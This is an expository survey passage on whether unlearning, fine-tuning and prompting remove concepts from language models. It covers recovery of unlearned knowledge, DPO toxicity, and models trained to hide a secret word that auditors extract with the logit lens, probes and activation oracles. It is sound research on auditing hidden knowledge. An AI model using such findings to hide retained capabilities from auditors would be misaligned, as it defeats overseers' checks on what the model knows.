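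The change in interview rates is the evidence that the edit worked, since nobody could have predicted it from the formula. Candussio and colleagues' edit also pushed Gemma's activations away from the chosen directions, but the model still used a listed word in nearly a third of its descriptions.

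## Does machine unlearning remove what a prompt leaves in place?

Machine unlearning changes a model's weights, so unlike a prompt or a steering edit, it could in principle remove the knowledge stored there. It's hard to check whether it does, because researchers can't simply inspect the weights to find a fact. Most of the evidence comes from the model's answers, its activations, and how easily it relearns the knowledge with further training.

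### How the main methods work

Engineers usually start with two collections of text: a forget set, which contains the unwanted material, and a retain set, which contains material the model should still handle well. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, so it minimises

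L = −L_forget

The cross-entropy has no upper limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises it as much as cutting the probability from 1 to 1 in 100. Training therefore keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and eventually ruins the model. Most versions add a term for the retain set:

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

This is called gradient difference, and α sets the weight given to the retain set. A popular variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), replaces the first term with a penalty that weakens as the unwanted answers become less likely.

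Another approach trains the model on substitute answers. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, used it to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. They trained an extra copy of the model heavily on the books and looked for words whose scores rose. They then lowered those words in the original model's scores:

s_generic = s_original − α ReLU(s_extra − s_original)

They combined this with a dictionary that swapped names from the books for neutral ones. The two steps gave a generic next word g at each position t, and the model learned to predict it:

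L = −average of log P(g_t | the text before t)

Afterwards, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Simpler versions of this approach train the model to answer "I don't know".

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on activations during training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it along with *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The loss is

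L = ‖h(forget) − c u‖² + α ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation there, u is a fixed random direction and c is a length. The first term pushes activations on the unwanted topic towards the random direction, and the second keeps other activations where they were.

None of these losses measures stored knowledge. Gradient ascent and substitute answers change which words the model is likely to produce, and RMU changes its activations at one layer. Training can lower all of these losses by making the knowledge harder to retrieve.

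### Prompts pass many of the same tests

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, prompted ordinary models to answer without any knowledge of Harry Potter, "as if you never knew about it". GPT-4 scored each answer to the 300 questions in *Who's Harry Potter?* from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. The prompt halved Llama 2 7B's score, a smaller drop than 20 steps of unlearning produced in the same model. With the prompt, Llama 2 13B scored lower than the 7B model did after those 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored lower than every unlearned version. These comparisons are partly between large and small models, and GPT-4 graded its own answers. Still, prompting seems to work better in models that are better at following instructions.

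The prompt also lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. After 120 steps of unlearning, the model still scored 55.7%.

TOFU is a benchmark of 4,000 questions about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the answers and then try to make it forget some of the authors. A one-line prompt had no effect on this benchmark, but a filter that searched for those authors' names blocked 92–100% of the answers it was supposed to block and let all the others through.

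A keyword filter can pass this test without changing the model's weights or activations, so passing can't show that knowledge is gone. A low score on the WMDP questions can't show it either. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting activations, without changing the weights, cut a model's accuracy on the computer-security questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

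Prompts can also lower scores on these questions. According to a table in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), accuracy on the biology questions was 70.9% for an unmodified model, 40.3% with a prompt and 28.3% after RMU. But the prompt also cut accuracy on MMLU, a general exam, from 61.3% to 41.7%, while RMU cut it to 57.5%. Much of the prompt's effect was therefore probably to make the model worse at answering questions in general.

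Thaker and colleagues argue that outputs are what matters if people can reach a model only through its owner's service. That is reasonable as long as users can't override the prompt. The argument doesn't apply to a model that anyone can download, since whoever runs it can leave out the prompt.

Some prompts are designed to make a model respond as if it had never been trained on certain data. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) applies this approach to text classification. The prompt shows the training example to be forgotten, but with the wrong label, then other examples with the right labels, then the text to classify. This can cancel the example's influence on the output, but its influence on the weights remains.

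Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, examined the internals of models that forget on request. With an ordinary prompt containing five examples, Llama 2 7B replied "forgot" to 90% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but it answered only 25% of the other questions correctly. After the researchers fine-tuned it to respond to a marker in the prompt that names what to forget, it replied "forgot" to 85% of the questions it was supposed to refuse and answered 80% of the others correctly.

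When the marker named Paris and the question was about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens showed "Paris" near the end of the prompt. "Forgot" appeared only at the last token, in the final layer. "Paris" also appeared when the marker named Japan instead, so it wasn't just there because the instruction contained the name. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

They also measured how often the correct answer was the lens's top word across the layers, but this measure is less convincing. It was zero when they fine-tuned only the last layer of Llama 2 7B, which leaves the earlier layers and any knowledge in them unchanged. A score of zero therefore can't mean that the model has forgotten.

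### Is the knowledge still in the weights?

Training an unlearned model on the forgotten material and watching how fast it recovers doesn't settle the question, because the training may be teaching it the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by retraining on some facts and testing others. They had models, mainly Llama 3 8B, unlearn facts such as the years of events in the 20th century. They then fine-tuned each model on 628 of the forgotten facts and tested it on another 157. The year of one event says almost nothing about the year of another, so the retraining couldn't teach the model the answers to the test. It could only undo a general habit of withholding them. The measure was

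recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The questions had four options, so guessing inflates this figure, but most of the knowledge had survived even after correcting for that. If the original model scored 70%, random guessing would still give a recovery rate of 25 / 70, or about 36%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

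The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to chance. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also add their facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) supports this caution. In a very small model, a probe that recognised naturally memorised text did no better than chance on text added by fine-tuning.

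A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a separate way, retraining on some of them might not restore the rest.

Other researchers have examined the weights more directly. The feed-forward network in each layer produces a weighted sum:

m = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_n v_n

Training fixes the value vectors v, and the model computes the coefficients c afresh for each text. Applying the unembedding to a value vector shows which words the vector promotes. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) report in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* that Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this method and found traces of supposedly forgotten knowledge in the value vectors. An earlier study by Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning by fine-tuning changed the coefficients in the last layers but left the value vectors unchanged.

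This is the most direct evidence about stored knowledge, and it suggests that unlearning works much like prompting. A prompt can also change the coefficients but not the value vectors. The main difference is that unlearning changes the coefficients for every user, with no instruction in the prompt.

Better imitation of a model that never learned the material doesn't solve the problem. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both languages, by minimising

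KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the English-only model's probability for each token and q is the bilingual model's. The difference fell almost to zero, so the two models behaved nearly identically. Yet when the researchers trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same for a model that had known multiplication and division. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs and still differ in what their weights retain.

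Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested the effect of repeated unlearning requests on a model. After 100 rounds of gradient ascent on texts such as paper abstracts and code, Yi-6B's accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Brief retraining on the forget set raised the two figures to 80.0% and 65.0%. The model could have relearned the forget set, but it wasn't retrained on the retain set, so the recovery there is better evidence that the ability had survived. When the unlearning used a learning rate six times as high, neither figure recovered beyond about 2%, so it had removed the knowledge, but by destroying the model's other abilities too.

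One method came closer to targeted removal by updating only the most influential weights. It cut accuracy on the forget set to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised this only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The researchers also didn't retrain this model on any of the forgotten material, although retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored performance in their main experiments.

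In the newest results, fine-tuning still recovers unlearned knowledge quickly. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), NPO lowered a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 26%, and fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised it to 63%. Sixty samples are unlikely to teach that much biology, so most of the increase is probably recovered knowledge. With the paper's own addition to NPO, fine-tuning raised accuracy only to 36%.

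### How many unlearned models resemble prompted ones?

A model's output can hide information that its activations still contain. Adding the same number to every token's score doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces. So if moving the final vector h along some direction v raises all the scores equally, then for any amount a

softmax(W(h + a v)) = softmax(W h)

where W is the unembedding matrix, so nothing stored along v shows in the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved a more general version, in which the scores need only rise by nearly the same amount.

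The theorem shows only that a model can hide knowledge this way. To test whether unlearned models do, the researchers trained a decoder to write answers from the activations at a single layer, using 80% of the questions in the forget set, and tested it on the rest. An unlearned Llama 2 7B gave 2004 as the year of a celebrity's party, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The pattern was similar for most methods on TOFU, on news articles and on the WMDP biology questions. RMU did well against linear probes, but the decoder recovered more from RMU models than from models unlearned by NPO.

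The decoder may overestimate how much knowledge was left. TOFU has about 20 questions per author, so a decoder trained on some of an author's questions could learn things that help it answer the rest. Running it on a model that was never trained on these authors would show how much it learns this way.

Lee, Kim and Jo used activation patching, which needs no training. They had a full model that knew the invented authors in TOFU, a clean model that had never learned about some of them, and an unlearned model. They copied the clean model's activations at one layer into the full model and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. Call this fall Δ_clean. They repeated the step with the unlearned model's activations to get Δ_unlearned. For each layer, the proportion erased is

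r = Δ_unlearned / Δ_clean

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The depth score averages r over the layers where the clean model's activations make a noticeable difference, with more weight for layers where Δ_clean is larger. If the unlearned model's activations still contain the fact, the full model's later layers can read it, and the score stays near 0. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model is no more help than the clean one.

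The researchers scored 150 unlearned versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. These are the scores for the best-performing version from each method:

| Method | What the training does | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Teaches the model to answer "I don't know" | 0.25 |
| GradDiff | Makes the old answers less likely and protects other text | 0.52 |
| NPO | Penalises the old answers | 0.62 |
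| RMU | Pushes activations towards a random direction | 0.67 |
| IdkDPO | Teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the old answers | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | Uses a simplified form of NPO | 0.74 |
| AltPO | Penalises the old answers and rewards plausible alternatives | 0.82 |
| UNDIAL | Trains the model on its own adjusted probabilities | 0.87 |

A score of 0.77 best separated models trained on the forgotten authors from models that weren't, and six of the eight methods scored below it. UNDIAL scored above it but did badly on other measures, because its outputs still made it easy to tell that the model had been trained on those authors. AltPO had the best overall result.

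A model that had only been prompted would score 0 once someone deleted the prompt. By this standard, only IdkNLL produces a model close to a prompted one. This is plausible because IdkNLL trains the model to give the reply that a prompt might ask for. In one IdkNLL model, yes-or-no questions had an average score of 0.62, while every other type scored below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that training has a deeper effect on yes-or-no questions because "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but has no connection to a person's name or a book title.

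The other methods removed or disrupted part of the knowledge. But the model learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that knowledge learned this way can be easier to remove. For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rates of 88% or more suggest that most standard methods leave a model much closer to a prompted one.

The depth scores also cast doubt on some evidence for and against removal. One model had supposedly forgotten that an author wrote "historical fiction". About 80% of this knowledge appeared to be gone when measured with the logit lens, but only 21% when measured with patching. Unlearning had probably shifted the activations into a form that the lens couldn't decode but the model's later layers could still use. Xu, Yue and colleagues argued against removal because a general measure of similarity between activations stayed almost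 perfect after a single round of unlearning. Lee, Kim and Jo found that this measure was poor at distinguishing models that knew the authors from models that didn't, scoring 0.65, compared with 0.97 for patching and 0.5 for guessing. High overall similarity is therefore weak evidence that a particular fact survived.

Unlearning often seems to act late in the network, as bans on single words did in Rana's experiments. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that in image classifiers, unlearning mainly changes the final classification weights and leaves earlier representations in place. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a similar pattern for deceptive behaviour in language models. The direction that distinguished two contrasting kinds of prompt was nearly unchanged at layer 8, but at layer 56 the activations had moved to the opposite side.

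An unlearned model can also fail in the same ways as a prompted one. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that the model supposedly made to forget Harry Potter described him correctly when asked in Russian. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that simply rewording questions or giving a few examples could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. Since rewording a question can't restore lost knowledge, these results suggest that the models still had it.

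### Which methods remove more?

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model against the kind of decoder they had used to test it:

L = L_forget + α L_retain − β L_probe

Here L_probe is the loss of the best decoder trained on the model's activations. The minus sign rewards the model when that decoder does badly. On news articles, this method reduced a score for reproducing the original text from 56.3 to 0.9, but the score rose to 26.8 after retraining on a small part of the forget set. For SAM, an earlier method designed to resist retraining, the score rose from 0 to 41.3. The paper describes this as a 61% improvement over SAM, but the figures in its table give 35%. The method is better than the alternatives, but retraining still restores nearly half of the original score.

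Distillation has given stronger results. Lee, Foote and colleagues first unlearned an ability and then trained a new model, with random weights, to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The new model received the visible behaviour but not the old weights, so it had little hidden ability to recover. In the best cases, it took about as long to learn the forgotten material as a model that had never seen it. A cheaper version damages the old weights instead of replacing them:

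θ′ = (1 − α) θ + α β N

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β sets its strength. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. A larger α removes more of the hidden ability but needs more training to repair the damage. At its strongest, this matched a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, for 60–80% of the computing cost.

Those results come from very small models. With a 2-billion-parameter model and the WMDP questions, the method improved resistance to retraining but lowered MMLU scores by nearly five points. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training did.

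The most reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also withstood further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training withstood it.

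Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists, which is why OpenAI's filter for creature words came too late for GPT-5.5.

Even complete removal doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning" and argue that developers would still need to filter content after a perfect deletion. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed that their filtered models could use biological information in the prompt. Models unlearned by rougher methods sometimes can't use what the prompt supplies. In examples from *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), a model unlearned with RMU answered a question about a forgotten author with meaningless letters, and one unlearned with NPO gave the wrong home city. The paper's modified training, which also teaches the model to use facts in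 the prompt, produced the right answer in both cases.

Even a model that had never read about goblins could write about them after a user described one, so a company that wanted to keep goblins out of the model's answers might still need to ban them in the prompt.

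## What changes when a model is fine-tuned to avoid a concept?

A company can train a model to stop mentioning goblins without removing its knowledge of them, and OpenAI's lasting fix for the habit of mentioning them was a change in training. Like unlearning, this fine-tuning changes the weights, but it targets behaviour rather than knowledge. It might weaken the concept itself, or leave it intact and change only how it affects the model's words. Most experiments have found the latter. The main exception concerns race, where training seems to have changed how a model interprets the words "black" and "white".

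### How training made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small open model with 24 layers, to write less toxic text and then looked for what had changed in its weights. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same text, one preferred and one not:

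L = −log σ(β [log (P(good) / P₀(good)) − log (P(bad) / P₀(bad))])

P is the probability that the model being trained produces a given continuation, P₀ is the same probability for the original model, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good continuation becomes more likely relative to the bad one. It depends on the model's internals only through these probabilities, so any internal change that shifts them in this direction lowers the loss.

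The researchers first looked for toxicity in the weights. Each feed-forward network adds up fixed value vectors, and it computes the coefficient for each one as

c = f(k · x)

where x is the incoming activation, k is a fixed key vector and f is close to zero for negative inputs. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on toxic comments and picked the 128 value vectors closest to its direction. Many of these promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting just one of them from the activations near the end of the network lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

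DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely altered the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic vectors were still there, but the model had learned to activate them less. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset δ in the residual stream, which turned k · x into k · x + k · δ. If k · x is 0.5 and k · δ is −0.45, only 0.05 is left and the toxic vector contributes almost nothing.

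To show that the ability remained, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven toxic keys by ten, which in this example would turn the 0.05 back into 0.5. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss of fluency. This is good evidence that the toxic vectors survived in the weights, but weaker evidence that DPO worked by turning them down, because making seven toxic vectors ten times as sensitive would probably make any version of the model more toxic.

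Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works by turning down toxic neurons (a neuron here is a key with its value vector). In each original model, they set only these neurons to their average activations after DPO. If that explanation were right, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. With the 256 most toxic neurons, it reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

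The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction and the others moved them towards it, with a net reduction in toxicity. The value vectors hardly changed in any of the four models. Yang and colleagues could also match DPO's reduction in toxicity by editing the original models' activations without training, although the edited models did somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences. Their work corrects the account of which neurons matter but supports the broader conclusion that DPO, much like a steering edit, changed the activity that affects the output and left most of the stored knowledge alone.

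### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already found something similar in much simpler models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper" to an ability the model already has. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)) for an input x.

In one experiment, a small transformer learned to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar, with far more practice on "a" than on "b". The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always contained one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one, which it apparently did. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's, and a linear probe could still read that count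 from its activations. The probe was less accurate after fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, so whether an ability survives depends partly on the learning rate.

Jain and colleagues also tested models that write short children's stories. These models had learned to include features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist, and the researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then retrained the models on stories with twists to see how quickly the habit returned. These are the shares of stories with a twist at the higher of two learning rates:

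| Training against twists | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% |
| None, because the model had never seen twists | 12% | 31% | 44% |

Before retraining, the model in the second row wrote no more twists than a model that had never seen any, so its stories alone would suggest that it had lost the ability. The 12% may mostly be mistakes by the classifier used to detect twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the model in the second row wrote many more twists than the model that was learning them for the first time.

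Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. If so, the difference between 56% and 31% is four stories. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single row, because all six fine-tuned models (three methods at two learning rates) were ahead of the control after 30 steps. Probes could also still detect information about twists in the models' activations, especially after training at the lower rate.

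### Training a model to obey "don't discuss X"

The toxicity and twist experiments each trained a model against one fixed behaviour. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, wanted a model that would avoid any topic prohibited in its prompt. In their example, a chatbot for students applying to British universities is told not to mention American ones.

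The researchers built the training data from about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas. For each pair, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote conversations in which a chatbot drifts from the permitted subject to the forbidden one. The same model then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject. The researchers used the original and corrected replies from the resulting 162,000 conversations as the pairs for DPO.

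The test conversations tended to lead towards the forbidden subject, and in some of them the user asked about it directly. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the subject:

| Model | Mentions without a ban | Mentions with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
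| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Castricato and colleagues say that naming a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt forbids it. Their figures support this only weakly. The rate of mentions rose by 3 points for the 7B model, with a stated uncertainty of 1.3, and didn't change for the 13B model. The evidence is stronger that neither model obeyed the ban before training.

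Training halved the mentions under a ban but left the rate without a ban at 34%, so the models still discussed the same subjects when allowed to. The test pairs didn't appear in the training data, so the training must have taught the models to connect an instruction with their choice of words rather than weakened those particular concepts. The experiment didn't measure activations, so it doesn't show where that connection is. The remaining 15–17% may overstate the failures, because GPT-4 counted any direct or indirect mention, which could include a polite refusal that names the forbidden subject.

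Current models have usually already had this kind of training. They obeyed most bans on particular words in tests by Candussio and colleagues and by Vasileva, but Rana found many failures when the forbidden word was the obvious answer.

### Hinting at a word without saying it

A model that avoids a concept as instructed might not need it for its task, so a trace of the concept in the activations is hard to interpret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, avoided this problem by training models on a task that requires the concept. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which each copy gives hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", without saying the word or confirming a correct guess.

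The secret word appeared nowhere in the prompts or the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from hints that fitted it. This avoids the main problem with the white bear study, where a trace of the word in the activations could be left over from reading the ban. The researchers also knew the secret word in advance, and representing it would clearly help the model while it wrote a hint.

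The logit lens often showed the secret word in the later layers of the network, from about layer 30 to layer 37 for "smile". It was strongest at ordinary tokens such as "a", "the" and commas, much like the concepts that Gemma 3 kept in mind while it copied sentences. To turn this into a test, Cywiński and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities at layer 32 over each whole answer and compared the result with other ways of finding the word:

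| Method | Share of attempts that found the word |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "My secret word is", after three rounds of play | 57.5% |
| Showing the hints to another model | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 35.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 12.0% |
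| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 35.0% |

The lens's 16.5% is low for an audit but far above chance, since the model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Averaging over the whole answer weakens a signal that comes in spikes. But hints about smiles could cause any model that processes them to represent the word "smile", even one with no secret word. A follow-up with three secret words, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), checked for this by taking the same readings from the original Gemma. Readings from the fine-tuned models helped a guesser, but those from the original Gemma did not.

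For an earlier draft of the follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models only on conversations about the secret, which made the readings from the models' activations unrealistically strong. The same concern applies to the 20 original models, which had similar training. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the readings still helped while a model was giving hints, but they were largely useless when it was refusing to reveal the word. The researchers suggest that the model can refuse without drawing on the secret, so the word is active in only some refusals.

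Starting the model's answer for it also worked less well on these models, because the training had strongly suppressed the secret word's English token. It worked noticeably better when the model was asked for the word in another language. The training had apparently blocked only one of the ways the model could express the concept.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, compared hinting with refusing more directly. Using five secret words, they trained some versions of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret and others to refuse questions about it. They read the activations with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When the hinting models gave a hint, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the exact word 93% of the time. The refusing models were harder to read. They also applied the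 logit lens to the average difference in activations between each fine-tuned model and the original. The secret word stood out in hints, but in refusals and unrelated answers it sometimes ranked no higher than a randomly chosen secret, particularly in the models trained to refuse.

A linear probe identified the secret word almost perfectly, even in answers about other subjects, which seemed to contradict the other evidence. But the probe may have learned to recognise the model rather than the word, because each fine-tuned model had only one secret and the training and test examples came from the same models.

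A concept can also be active in the oracles without appearing in their answers. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on the activations of the secret-word models, the oracles became worse at naming the secret they had been trained on. For hinting models trained only on the game, the oracle trained on the original Qwen named the right word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside those oracles. The failure arose in the middle-to-late layers, where an oracle turns the activations it receives into an answer.

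Secret-word models show that a forbidden concept can stay active and useful inside a model while training keeps it out of the text. They don't show that it always stays active. How active it is depends on whether producing the answer requires it.

### When training changes how a model reads a word

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a case where training seems to have changed the representation. They compared the base version of Llama 3 with its aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and safe. They used 9,232 explicit and implicit prompts to measure associations. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that black is related to a negative word such as "revolver". In the implicit prompts, they asked it to assign "black" and "white" to words such as "revolver" and "wallet", without mentioning race.

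In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced agreement with the explicit statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, it raised the rate at which the model paired "black" with the negative word from 64.1% to 91.4%, when an unbiased model should do so half the time. The aligned model's rate was 38.5% when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", and 93.6% when they said that black and white were colours.

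This pattern suggested that the aligned model was reading "black" as a colour. To check, the researchers used activation patching on the 8-billion-parameter models. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and copied them into the question "What does [MASK] refer to? Choose one: race or color", in place of the masked word. Their score is

r = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

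where each Δ is the average change in an answer's probability after the copying. A positive score means that the activations pointed more towards colour than race.

| Source of the activations | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" with no context | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white" described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

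The base model allowed for both race and colour as meanings of the ambiguous words, while the aligned model treated them almost exactly as it treated colours. The names pushed the aligned model strongly towards answering "race", so it wasn't just avoiding that answer. Sun and colleagues propose that the model's safeguards against stereotypes are triggered only when it represents race.

Making the aligned 8-billion-parameter model more aware of race reduced its implicit bias. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the text "Race: black and white" lowered the rate of implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat these ambiguous words as racial terms lowered the rate to 42.4% and also reduced explicit bias.

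Sun and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the early layers worked better than fine-tuning only the late ones, but the resulting implicit rates, 42.3% and 58.7% respectively, are about equally far from the unbiased rate of 50%. Fine-tuning the early layers had a clearer advantage in side effects. The model failed to give a clear answer to 3.7% of the questions about explicit bias, compared with 17.4% after fine-tuning the late layers.

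The harm is harder to establish than the change in representation. Revolvers are often black, so a model processing the words as colours could pair the two without any racial association. The researchers count any pairing that a reader could plausibly take as racial, which is a reasonable standard for a product but doesn't show that the model has a stronger racial stereotype. It is also uncertain whether recognising race triggers a safeguard, as proposed. The 8-billion-parameter model used for the patching and the remedies agreed with 61.1% of the explicit statements, even though they were plainly about race. A reliable safeguard should have made that figure much lower.

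Even so, the experiment is good evidence that training can change which meaning of a word becomes active. It doesn't show that alignment removed any knowledge about race, because the model still associated names with race. The remedy also seems to contradict Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, where removing information about race made decisions fairer. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. In the hiring study, names on a résumé already made race available to the model, and the edit stopped race from affecting the decision. In the word-pairing task, the model had to detect that race might be relevant before it could avoid bias.

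### Removing a concept while the model learns

Fine-tuning can also create an unwanted link between a concept and a model's behaviour. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent this by finding directions that represent the unwanted concept and projecting them out of the activations during training, as in activation steering. Later layers then receive nothing along those directions, so changing the activity along them at that point can't lower the loss, and training doesn't push the model to base the new behaviour on them. After training, the model runs without the edit.

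Casademunt and colleagues tried this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They kept the training examples the same but removed the relevant directions during training, which made such answers about ten times rarer without hurting performance on the narrow task.

The method aims to make the new behaviour depend less on the concept, not to erase the concept from the model. The original model's knowledge can stay in the weights, and the concept can become active again after training. The method covers only the directions that researchers remove, so the model could still learn to rely on related information in other directions. Researchers also have to know which concept to remove before they train the model.

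## Does suppressing one concept distort its neighbours?

The direction that represents goblins in a model's activations probably overlaps with the direction for gremlins, so suppressing goblins could affect gremlins too. The internal representation of gremlins could weaken. The model could also represent gremlins as strongly as before but avoid them in its answers, or mention them more often as a substitute for goblins. Most experiments measure only answers, so they can show whether suppression changes what a model writes about related concepts, but not what happens to those concepts in the activations or weights.

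### Overlapping directions

Suppose an engineer projects the goblin direction v out of an activation h, and u is the gremlin direction. Both directions have length 1. The gremlin score changes from u · h to

u · h′ = u · h − (v · h)(u · v)

The loss is the goblin score multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. Take h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0.8, 0.6). The cosine u · v is 0.96 and the goblin score v · h is 2, so

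u · h′ = 2.2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.28

The edit was meant to remove goblins, but it also removes 87% of the gremlin score. The remaining 0.28 comes from the part of u at right angles to v, which gremlins don't share with goblins. The score along a direction at right angles to v, such as (0.8, −0.6), is 1 both before and after the edit.

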